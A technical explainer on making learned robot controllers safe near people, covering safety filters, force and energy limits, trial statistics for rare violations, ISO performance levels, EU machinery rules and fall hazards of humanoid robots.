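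A reachability filter does the equivalent calculation in advance for every state. It stores the smallest future margin if the robot acts as safely as possible. For the braking arm, that value is h − v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the strongest braking. The simplest filter lets the policy act until the value nears zero and then takes over completely, here about 16 mm from the wall. Calculating the values exactly is practical only for small systems. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a table with ten values of each would need 10¹⁴ cells. Researchers therefore train networks to approximate the values, but those networks can be wrong in states their training data did not cover.

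### Why contact is hard for filters

A safety filter that reliably keeps a robot from hitting a wall can fail when the robot has to touch the wall. A barrier function based only on contact force isn't useful before contact, because the force is zero however fast the arm approaches. At first touch the dynamics switch, and the force can exceed its limit within milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that the dynamics switch again when the contact slides or sticks, so a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when the contact changes.

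After touch, the barrier condition for a force limit F_max on a surface of stiffness k is

u ≤ α(F_max − kδ)/k

where δ is how far the surface has given way. For a limit of 50 N, α at 20 per second and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the hand may move at 13 mm/s at first touch. If the surface is metal with a stiffness of 1,000 N/mm, the right answer is 1 mm/s. A filter with the wrong stiffness would allow 13 times that speed. Should sensors and motors respond 10 ms late while the arm keeps moving at 13 mm/s, the force would rise by about 10 N on the softer surface but by 133 N on the metal.

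Mulkana and colleagues limited kinetic energy before contact so that they did not have to predict the force. On the real UR3e, their filter scaled down any speed at which ½mv² would exceed 0.30 J. In 360 handovers with 12 participants, the force at the robot's wrist stayed below 10 N, and below 7 N in 95% of trials.

However, their claim that the energy cap guarantees less than 50 N does not follow. They used a mass of 0.93 kg, about that of the gripper alone, so the cap allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. In the mass-and-spring model, 0.30 J on a pinned hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm produces a peak of 212 N. Even with the softer 17 N/mm derived from the volunteer tests, the peak is 101 N. Keeping the peak below 50 N with the stiffer spring would require a cap of 0.017 J, or about 0.19 m/s. The measured forces were low because the robot approached gently in those trials, but the filter would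 have allowed a harder impact.

### Caution against trust

Researchers who distrust filters object that they can keep a robot from doing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift a bag without spilling its contents. A filter that took over near the limit prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The filter for fingertip forces in *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) always has a permitted command available because it may reduce the manipulation force to zero. The hand can then satisfy every limit without moving the object.

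The opposing argument is that without a filter, test results are the only evidence that a policy will stay within its limits. The gear-assembly policy succeeded in 80% of trials, which answers the objection about useful work, but it pressed harder than its limit in most of the successful ones. Ding and colleagues themselves plan to add a filter to obtain rigorous guarantees.

The evidence suggests that much of the task performance lost to a filter comes from how engineers build it. In the bag study, replacing the abrupt filter with a smoother one raised the share of trials that a real arm completed safely from 38% to 80%. Filters are best justified for limits on position, speed and energy, which a robot can predict fairly well. For contact force, a filter with a poor model may block useful commands and miss violations. A filter is ordinary software unless engineers have built and assessed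 it as a safety function.

### How often the filter intervened

A study that uses a filter should also report the intervention rate, the share of control steps in which the filter changed the policy's command. Suppose two robots each complete 100 trials without a violation, but the filter changed 0.1% of commands on one and 40% on the other. The second policy kept heading for the limit, and the filter kept correcting it. If a wall is 3 cm closer than the filter's map shows, the second robot will probably hit it, while the first may never go near it.

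Long stretches of free motion lower the correction rate, just as they lower time in violation, so it helps to report the rate separately for the approach and for contact. The average size of the correction also matters, because trimming 0.25 m/s to 0.24 m/s is a much smaller change than stopping the arm. A rate near zero can mean that the policy commands cautious motions or that the filter's limit is too loose to have any effect. An engineer can tell these apart by sending a deliberately excessive command in empty space and checking that the filter reduces it.

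Mulkana and colleagues do not report an intervention rate, and their hardware trials include no comparison without the filter, so the policy alone could account for the low forces. Without that rate, it is also hard to tell how much the filter affected accuracy. In 30 separate reaching trials, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. They attribute part of the error to the filter, which they say suppresses small corrections near the target. But their formula leaves any command below 0.80 m/s unchanged, and corrections near a hand should be far slower than that. The low-pass filter that smooths the commands, or the differences between simulation and reality that they also mention, may explain more of the error.

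Calculating the rate takes little extra work if the robot saves commands before and after the filter. He and Deng use software to clip the gains their insertion policy outputs, and they record the raw output, the clipped command and the robot's physical response separately.

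## Testing a learned controller: trials, changed conditions and statistics

Penalties, compliant control and filters make violations rarer, but a controller's design doesn't show how often it will still break a limit, so engineers have to run trials and count the violations. The choice of trials limits what they can conclude, and a controller that breaks no limits in testing could still break one later.

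### Designing the test

Engineers have to set the limits before measuring the forces, because setting them afterwards can make a failing controller pass. In *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of a robot that can decline risky actions, the violation rate was 45% with a single limit of 50 N for every task. It fell to 8.6% with a separate limit for each task, based on the forces in expert demonstrations. One reason for the change was that the experts themselves often exceeded 50 N. But limits taken from successful trials can be far too loose, as with the 260 N limit for handling butter.

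The engineer chooses which saved version of the policy to test, then freezes it so that its weights, settings and surrounding software stay the same throughout the test. If ten versions each succeed 80% of the time and the engineer tries each one 20 times, the best score will be about 93% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the chosen version's success rate, and fresh trials of that version would remove the bias.

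A comparison should test every controller under the same starting conditions. In an insertion task, for example, trial 17 should use the same hole position, friction and force limit for every controller. Otherwise, one controller could score better just because its trials were easier.

Running the same training method with different random seeds can also produce quite different policies, as it did for the four-legged robot. The sample size for a claim about a training method is therefore the number of seeds, while the sample size for a claim about a policy that a company wants to install is the number of trials with that policy.

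The log should record the policy's requests, the applied commands and the robot's physical response separately. The results also have to include every trial, even those in which the robot made no progress. In *FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, 2026), another simulation study, a hand-written recovery rule broke none of 25 fragile gears after they had slipped in the gripper, but it also failed to fit any of them.

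### The tilted-hole study

The insertion study by He and Deng (September 2026) follows most of this advice. Before comparing learned controllers, they ran 63 simulated insertions with a conventional controller, 21 at each of three fixed gains, and all succeeded. The 95th percentile of peak force was 1.3 N higher at the highest gain than at the lowest. They chose force limits ranging from 6.5 N, which is strict relative to these peaks, to 9 N, which is lenient. The simulated hole has no breaking strength, so they could not base the limits on damage tests.

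They trained their method, CG-RL, with five seeds and kept the final policy from each run. The main test covered every combination of three force limits, three permitted gain ranges and four friction values. They ran 32 trials per seed for each combination, or 5,760 trials per method. The last column of the table covers the hard cases, which they defined in advance as force limits of at most 7.5 N with a friction coefficient of at least 0.85.

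| Controller | Completed | Completed within force limit | Same, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-RL, receives the force limit | 96.5% | 85.8% | 72.3% |
| Same, without the force limit | 95.1% | 82.4% | 66.6% |
| Receives the gain range instead | 95.3% | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Different force penalty, receives both | 93.8% | 73.6% | 51.3% |
| Conventional, fixed gain | 69.7% | 50.1% | 19.3% |

The five CG-RL policies had similar insertion success rates (standard deviation 1.5 percentage points), but their rates of success within the force limit varied far more (7.7 points). With five seeds and that much variation, the 95% confidence interval for the method's rate of success within the limit is about 76 to 95%. Treating all 5,760 trials as independent would give 85 to 87%, which is about ten times too narrow.

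In the hard cases, CG-RL beat the fixed-gain controller by 53 points (p = 0.0075 after correction for multiple comparisons). That test assumes that each seed's difference between the two controllers comes from a roughly bell-shaped distribution. He and Deng also ran an exact test without this assumption, which flips the signs of the seeds' differences in every possible combination. Five seeds allow only 32 combinations, so the exact test's two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, however large the effect. A sixth seed would have lowered this minimum to 0.031. CG-RL did not differ significantly from any other learned controller.

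The policy with the best overall score never received the force limit and was cautious everywhere. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy responds to the limit it receives. To test this response directly, He and Deng ran frozen policies at eleven limits between 6.5 and 9 N. The output that sets the insertion speed, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.28 per newton when the policy received the limit and hardly changed when it did not.

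At the strictest of these limits, 6.5 N, CG-RL completed only 36.9% of insertions without a violation, though the version that did not receive the limit completed 3.1%. Both could still insert the peg, so the difference was in how hard they pressed.

The policy requested a gain of about 1,550 in every permitted range, and the software clipped this to the nearest permitted value. The applied gain therefore changed with the range, which could have been mistaken for adaptation by the policy if requests and commands had not been logged separately. Replacing the policy's requests with a constant 1,550 made no significant difference to the results.

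### Changed conditions

He and Deng then changed the simulated conditions without retraining. The table gives the share of trials completed within the force limit.

| Change | CG-RL | CG-RL without force limit input | Fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction below the training range | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Friction above the training range | 14.9% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 92.7% | 34.6% |
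| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.7% |
| Hole position varies twice as much | 84.6% | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Sensor noise | 94.4% | 91.5% | 34.6% |
| Hardest changes combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CG-RL tolerated noise and a misplaced hole but not stiff contact or high friction. If these four changes acted independently, multiplying their separate success rates would predict success in about 4% of the 1,440 combined trials, or more than 50, but none succeeded. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss how badly they interact.

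The sensitivity to stiffness is also a reason not to expect 85.8% from a real robot. If the real contact is 25% stiffer than the simulated one, the true rate may be closer to 32.5%. The simulator also gave the policy the hole's exact position and an axial force taken directly from the contact, and it treated the peg and the hole's walls as rigid.

In a follow-up, *From Documented Strengths to Force Limits*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a real xArm6 arm. They calculated force limits from published material strengths, retrained the policy for the arm and had it insert a nail into acrylic and foam board. It succeeded in 9 of 13 trials (95% confidence interval 39 to 91%). Part of the logging was incomplete, and they report the force from only one fully recorded trial, where it peaked at 9.6 N. They call the trials a feasibility demonstration. One force record is not enough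 to confirm or refute the compliance rate from the simulation.

### FORGE on a real arm

NVIDIA's *FORGE* (2024), unrelated to the humanoid study of the same name, provides better hardware evidence. Its policies also receive a force limit, and training in simulation penalises any force above it. *FORGE* varies the controller gain at random during training so that the policy learns to handle different values, whereas CG-RL chooses its own gain.

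The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without retraining. Each method had 45 trials per task, covering three seeds, five positions on the table and errors of up to 5 mm in the part's position. IndustReal, in the last column, is an earlier method that does not measure force.

| Task | Success | Average force | Average peak force | Average peak force, IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
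| Insert an 8 mm peg | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N | 21.2 N |
| Fit a gear | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N | 20.5 N |
| Thread a nut | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N | 22.3 N |

The policies pressed much more gently than IndustReal, but whether they kept to the limit depends on whether it applies to average or peak force. A separate test of different gains used a limit of 7.5 N, which the paper compares with the average force. If the main trials used the same limit, their average peak force was 1.7 to 2 times as high as the limit. Most of those trials would then be violations under the tilted-hole study's criterion, which counts any moment above the limit. The standard errors for the success rates match the formula for 45 independent trials, but the trials came from only three policies, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

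A buckle that needs 15 N to snap shut gave a clearer test of whether the policy responds to its limit. The robot started with a limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N whenever it did not detect success. In nine of ten runs, it closed the buckle only on the third attempt, with a limit of 17.5 N. In the other run, it closed the buckle with a limit of 12.5 N, so it must have exceeded that limit.

Rah and Oh studied the same kind of policy in simulation and found peak forces of about 1.5 times the limit. When they set the limit 5 N below each gear's breaking force, half the gears broke. None broke in 200 trials with a limit of 10 N, well below the average breaking force of 38 N. An engineer therefore needs to measure a policy's overshoot first and set the force limit low enough to allow for it.

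### What zero violations prove

Suppose a robot breaks its limit with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

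| Trials without a violation | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

After 300 trials without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 insertions a day, that could still mean up to about ten violations a day. The bound applies per trial, so converting it to an hourly rate requires the number of contacts per hour.

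If k violations occur, the exact binomial bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k violations or fewer. One violation in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. An engineer who discards a test after a violation and starts again until one comes out clean cannot use these figures.

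Published bounds can differ for the same result. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate. This means an upper bound of 16.8% on the failure rate, compared with 14% in the table. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the table allows the full 5% on one side. For a safety limit, the one-sided bound is usually the relevant one. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) applies a slightly tighter version of the exact bound to robot policies, to get the same confidence from fewer trials.

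Comparing two controllers takes more trials than many studies run. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. If all success rates are assumed equally likely before the trials, there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

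Simulated trials can replace some real trials, but not many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a method that pairs real and simulated trials and corrects for the simulator's bias. The method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

### When trials repeat each other

The bounds assume that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will meet at work. *Physical AI* warns that trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous operation. If someone bolts the fixture down 1 mm from its usual place, all the trials on it share the same offset.

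Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each set-up, ρ the correlation between trials in the same set-up, and n_eff roughly the number of independent trials that would give the same information. Suppose the 300 clean trials came from 10 set-ups with 30 trials each. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 6.6%. If every trial in a set-up always has the same outcome, they are worth only 10, and the bound is 26%. In a simulator without randomness, repeating the same start 300 times gives one result 300 times.

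Adding set-ups therefore helps more than repeating trials in the same set-up. Remounting the fixture, changing the batch of parts and testing on different days take time, but 30 trials in each of 10 set-ups can give less information than 5 trials in each of 20. If the correlation between trials in the same set-up is 0.2, the 100 trials in the second plan give about as much information as 56 independent trials.

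Even when trials are independent, the bound they give on the failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. In Rah and Oh's clean trials, a policy inserted 256 of 256 fragile gears without breaking one, which gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the breakage rate when gears don't slip. When the gear slipped 5 mm in the gripper, 3 of 25 broke, even though the robot had a recovery procedure.

### Searching for rare violations

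Finding rare failures through ordinary trials takes many trials. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, estimate about 2,800 trials per expected failure when the failure rate is 3.6 in 10,000. Stress tests use the time better by concentrating on conditions likely to cause trouble, such as worn parts, a slipping grip or high friction.

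In an adversarial search, software chooses the test conditions. It changes the hole's position, the friction or a push on the arm, keeps the changes that raise the force, and repeats. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes one form, adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *ROBOGATE* itself concentrates its trials near the boundary between success and failure. Such searches are good at finding faults to fix, but because they favor difficult conditions, 40 violations in 100 adversarial trials do not mean a 40% violation rate in normal use.

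Importance sampling recovers the ordinary rate by weighting each trial:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ vᵢ · P(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)

Here vᵢ is 1 if trial i had a violation and 0 otherwise, P is how often the trial's condition s occurs at work, and q is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose high friction affects 1% of parts at work, but the engineer uses high-friction parts in half of 200 trials. Each high-friction trial then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 10 of these trials have a violation and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02/200, or 0.1%. If high friction had been as common in the test as it is at work, only about two of the 200 trials would have included it.

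However, a single violation at normal friction would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 1.1%, because each trial there has a weight of 1.98. And 100 clean trials at normal friction are consistent with a violation rate of up to 3% in those conditions, so 0.1% is not an upper bound. The method also requires measuring the true share of high-friction parts. Two laboratories can easily get different estimates, so *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) proposes a procedure that, with high probability, gives the same estimate when repeated.

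### Estimating forces beyond the recorded peaks

A count of violations ignores how close the other trials came to the limit. Extreme-value methods use that information by fitting a curve to the highest episode peaks and extending it to forces that nobody has recorded. The common version takes all peaks above a threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess y:

P(peak > u + y, given peak > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

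The scale σ describes how far the peaks typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail decays. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A negative ξ means the force has a finite maximum.

Suppose 30 of 300 episodes peak above 8 N, the fitted scale is 0.8 N, and the limit is 12 N. The estimated violation rate then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Estimated share of episodes above 12 N |
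|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.3%, or 1 in 320 |

With only 30 peaks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.18, so the data can hardly distinguish between these three rows. Lowering the threshold adds more peaks, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the formula may then describe the tail poorly.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the theory behind the fit requires independent samples from one distribution. A robot that usually slides a part in smoothly but occasionally jams it produces forces from two distributions. If no jam occurred during the test, the fit describes only the smooth insertions and can't predict the force of a jam. In the gear simulations, the highest peak force rose from 36.7 N in clean trials to 48.3 N after the slip.

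Conformal prediction gives a probability that the next trial's peak force will stay within a limit, without requiring an engineer to choose a curve. Suppose the engineer records the peak force in N trials, and the next trial is exchangeable with them, meaning that any order of the N + 1 results is equally likely. If there are no ties, the next peak stays at or below the k-th smallest recorded peak with probability k/(N + 1), according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). After 99 trials, the next peak has a 99% chance of staying below the highest one so far.

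The 1% is an average over many possible sets of 99 trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3% for 99 clean trials. An engineer has only one set, and for about one set in twenty, the true chance of exceeding that set's highest peak is more than 3%.

Singh and colleagues applied a conformal bound to force violations in simulated household tasks. At each decision, the robot generated eight candidate actions and selected one, and a small network estimated the risk that this action would break the force limit. The robot declined the action if the risk was above a threshold set from earlier decisions. The aim was to keep violations to at most 5% of executed actions. The rate dropped from 8.6% to 3.1%, while the robot still executed 80% of the actions it selected. A threshold tuned on separate data, without a guarantee, did almost as well, with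 a violation rate of 3.4% and 79% of selected actions executed.

The reduction is useful, but the guarantee has gaps. Across repeated random splits of the data into calibration and test sets, the violation rate exceeded 5% in 14% of the splits. Some of these misses are expected because the bound holds only on average. A more basic problem is that the calibration formula counts violations as a share of all decisions, including declined ones, whereas the stated guarantee covers only executed actions. If the robot executes 80% of its decisions and 5% of all decisions lead to violations, then 6.25% of executed actions lead to violations.

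Exchangeability is also hard to maintain outside the laboratory. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons including measurements that depend on earlier ones, worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior. A delivery of stiffer parts would have the same effect, and the engineer would need new trials with those parts before relying on the old threshold.

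## Deciding whether a learned controller may run near people and hardware

Trials measure how often a learned controller breaks a limit in the conditions tested. Before the controller runs beside people, an engineer also has to show that an untested situation or a broken sensor is unlikely to hurt anyone. Most of that evidence comes from the design of the machine around the controller.

### From hazards to safety functions

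A risk assessment begins with a list of ways someone could get hurt, such as the arm trapping a hand against the bench. For a programmed robot, the engineer can follow the programmed path and note the contacts along it. A learned controller has no fixed path, so the list has to cover every posture the arm can reach, every speed its motors allow and every way it can turn the tool.

The engineer then assigns a safety function to each hazard that the control system has to prevent. For example, one function might stop the arm whenever it moves faster than 0.25 m/s. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, bases the required reliability on how severe the injury would be, how often people enter the danger area, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the function needs performance level d when people have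 a fair chance of escape and level e when they have hardly any.

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows how long one robot would have to run continuously without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the upper end of the range.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
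| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |

The figure for level d comes from the rule of three, applied to hours instead of trials. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 robot-years. A hundred robots would need almost three and a half years, and nobody could change the design during that time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

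Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the design and its components' failure data. Suppose a speed monitor has two channels, each able to stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. A self-test every 24 hours finds a failed channel and stops the robot. Both channels then fail independently within the same 24 hours at a rate of (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a shared cause such as overheating accounts for 2% of failures, it disables both channels more often, at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which still falls within level d.

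This calculation works for parts that break at random, but a neural network can fail without any part breaking. If it mistakes a crouching worker for a box, it will probably do so again whenever a similar scene occurs, and a second channel running the same network will make the same mistake. Component catalogues don't list failure rates for such mistakes. ISO 13849-1 handles design errors in ordinary software with rules for specifying, writing and testing it, but these rules are hard to apply to behaviour that nobody wrote down.

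### Why a violation rate is a different number

These figures are not comparable with a policy's violation rate, because a violation is something the robot does, while a dangerous failure is a loss of protection that may have no visible effect at first. For example, the arm can work normally for weeks with a dead speed monitor. Three hundred clean insertions of 25 seconds each take about two hours, so they show only that the policy breaks its limit less than about 1.4 times per hour. That bound is more than a million times the level d figure, but the ratio does not show that the policy is that much less safe.

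When a policy requests excessive speeds much more often than its speed monitor fails, the monitor's failure rate largely determines how often unprotected motion begins. Suppose the policy requests an excessive speed once an hour and the monitor fails dangerously once in a million hours. While the monitor works, it stops the arm at every excessive request. After it fails, the next request gets through, on average within an hour. Unprotected motion therefore begins about once in a million hours. Raising the request rate to 60 an hour barely changes that figure, but the robot would then stop about every minute, which would make it impractical to use.

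So with a good safety function, the policy's violation rate mostly determines whether the robot is useful. Without one, the robot carries out every request that exceeds its limits. The policy itself would then have to achieve something like the level d figure, and since there is no component data from which to calculate its failure rate, only the 340 robot-years of testing could show that it does. The testing would have to cover real working conditions, and the policy could not change during it.

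### Rated limits around an untrusted policy

Engineers usually let the policy command any motion and place independent safety functions between it and the motors. They call a function safety-rated, or rated, once they have established its performance level. A safety filter that corrects the policy's commands can reduce the number of stops, but it doesn't replace a rated function.

| Safety function | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
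|---|---|---|
| Speed monitoring | Hard impacts from the moving arm | Sharp or hot tools |
| Force monitoring | A lasting squeeze on a trapped hand | The first milliseconds of an impact |
| Space limiting | Motion beyond a set boundary | Objects that fall or fly across it |
| Separation monitoring | Contact with someone who approaches | People the sensor misses |
| Emergency stop | Further motion once someone presses the button | Anything faster than a human reaction |

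Some developers want the policy and the safety functions to share more information. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, Amit Goel of the chip maker Nvidia argues that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" should communicate often and with more context. Nvidia's new system for humanoids interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it continue. Samuel Reeves, whose company Fort Robotics makes safety controllers, describes robots that also receive a person's location and pose from sensors around the workspace.

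Giving the safety system more context from the policy could prevent needless stops, but it also lets the policy's errors weaken the protection. If the system raises the speed limit whenever the policy reports a box ahead, the policy can remove the lower limit by mistaking a person for a box in a single image. A cautious design would let information from components without a safety rating tighten a limit but never loosen it.

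Limits on speed, force and space also fail when the harm comes from something else, such as a sharp tool. A blade with an edge 0.05 mm wide that touches skin along 20 mm has a contact area of 0.01 cm². At 10 N, the pressure is 1,000 N/cm², more than five times the quasi-static limit for the back of the hand. No practical force limit makes that safe, so the engineer has to cover the blade, choose another tool or keep people away.

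Dropped loads are another gap. A 2 kg part that falls 1 m lands with about 20 J, roughly 160 times the kinetic energy of the example arm at 0.25 m/s. A protective stop can cause the drop if it cuts power to a gripper that needs power to hold on. A spring-closed gripper avoids this. Stopping can also leave a hand clamped under the arm, so workers need a way to move the joints without motor power.

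Finally, a policy may pick up the wrong object. It could stay within every limit and still hand someone a pan straight from the stove. Rated functions normally have no information about what the gripper holds, so it is more reliable to keep dangerous objects out of the robot's reach.

### Validation without a fixed programme

Validation checks whether the robot, tool, workpiece and safety functions together meet the requirements of the risk assessment. COVR requires the tester to run the final programme, but a learned controller may take a new path on every attempt, so this rule has no direct equivalent for it.

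A neural network with frozen weights can return the same command every time it receives the same input, but camera images almost never repeat exactly, and a small change in the image can lead to a different motion. The Wall Street Journal report is therefore only roughly right when it describes traditional industrial robots as deterministic and humanoids with AI as probabilistic.

Testing every possible contact would take far too long. A work area of 1 m by 1 m by 0.5 m can be divided into 500 cubes with sides of 10 cm. Testing each cube from six directions, three times per direction, would require 9,000 impacts. At five minutes per impact, that would take 750 hours for one tool and one workpiece.

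A better approach is to test the worst motions that the safety functions permit. The engineer calculates which postures give the arm its largest effective mass, then writes a test programme that runs in place of the policy and drives the arm into the measuring device in those postures, at the rated speed limit and rated motor force. If these contacts pass, gentler ones should pass too, whatever path the policy produces. The tests should still include some slow contacts, because a slowly rising force can take longer to trigger the arm's collision detection.

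This approach makes the robot slower. Suppose the example arm has an effective mass of 4 kg in its usual posture but 8 kg in another, and its motors can push with 50 N. In the mass-and-spring model, keeping the peak force on a pinned hand below 280 N requires a speed limit of 0.41 m/s in the usual posture and 0.29 m/s in the other. The lower limit has to apply even if the policy never used the second posture in a trial, unless a rated function keeps the arm out of it.

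Tool edges have a larger effect. If the policy can turn a bracket so that an edge of 0.4 cm² leads, the tester has to assume that it will. In the 8 kg posture, the robot would have to slow to about 0.11 m/s to keep the edge's pressure on the back of the hand below the transient limit. Covering the edge would probably cost less than running the robot at that speed.

The engineer also has to test the safety functions in the finished cell by deliberately commanding an excessive speed, disconnecting a sensor, blocking the scanner's view and measuring how far the arm travels before it stops. Trials with the actual policy are still needed to find out how often it drops parts, triggers stops or damages workpieces, because the worst-case contacts don't show this.

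### Approval and the rules behind it

In the EU, the company that assembles a robot application usually approves it itself. It compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For a learned controller, the approval should identify the exact version of the policy, the rated limits, the tools and workpieces, and the area where the robot may work. Without these details, nobody can check later whether the robot in use matches the one that was approved.

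ISO 10218:2025 is the main reference for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report, the revision states functional safety requirements that the old edition only implied, and it adds requirements for cybersecurity as far as it affects safety. Both changes matter for learned controllers. For example, an intruder who can upload new network weights may also be able to raise a speed limit.

ISO 13482 is the closest counterpart to ISO 10218 for homes and public places, which ISO 10218 excludes. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry people. ISO's revision extends the standard to service robots more generally.

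The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. ISO 10218's listing in the Official Journal under the Directive does not automatically carry over, so a manufacturer has to check whether the standard is also listed under the Regulation.

The Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. Machines with such systems built in need the same assessment, but only for those systems. The rule covers learning systems that perform safety functions, so it does not apply to a learned policy beneath a conventional speed monitor. It may apply to a learned person detector that triggers the protective stop. People can still argue about whether "self-evolving" describes a network trained once and then frozen. A manufacturer can avoid the question by keeping learning out of the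 safety functions, which also makes the design easier to validate.

The Regulation also requires a self-evolving system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer has to record data on the system's safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

The EU's 2026 omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This does not by itself delay the Machinery Regulation, which is a separate law, so robot makers should prepare for January 2027.

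### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of these arrangements make the robot safe by stopping it, which fails for a robot that has to keep its balance. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore says in Mint that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you", and some models weigh nearly 90 kg.

By a rough estimate, a robot 1.7 m tall and weighing 80 kg releases about 670 J if it topples like a rigid pole, which is more than 5,000 times the energy of the example arm. Its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The falling robot also reaches 1.7 m across the floor, farther than the 1.19 m separation distance calculated earlier for an arm. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore injure someone the robot would otherwise have missed.

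ISO is writing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. The committee therefore chose to cover industrial mobile robots that can fall when they lose power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, so publication is due around May 2028. The committee is trying to avoid overlap with ISO 13482 and with ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

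Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and considers the standards for such work far from ready. Eighteen months from October 2026 is April 2028, so some robots could be working without fences before the standard appears. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

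David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, says that his company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. This could reduce the area it falls across, but the robot still has to control the collapse, which may be impossible after a complete loss of power. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Wheels are the simpler solution for work that doesn't involve stairs or rough ground.

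Separation is still the practical choice in at least one factory, an auto-parts plant where Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage. A cage that is strong enough and far enough away contains a fall, and nobody has to prove anything about the policy's behaviour near people. But separation also removes much of the reason for building a robot that can work in spaces made for humans.

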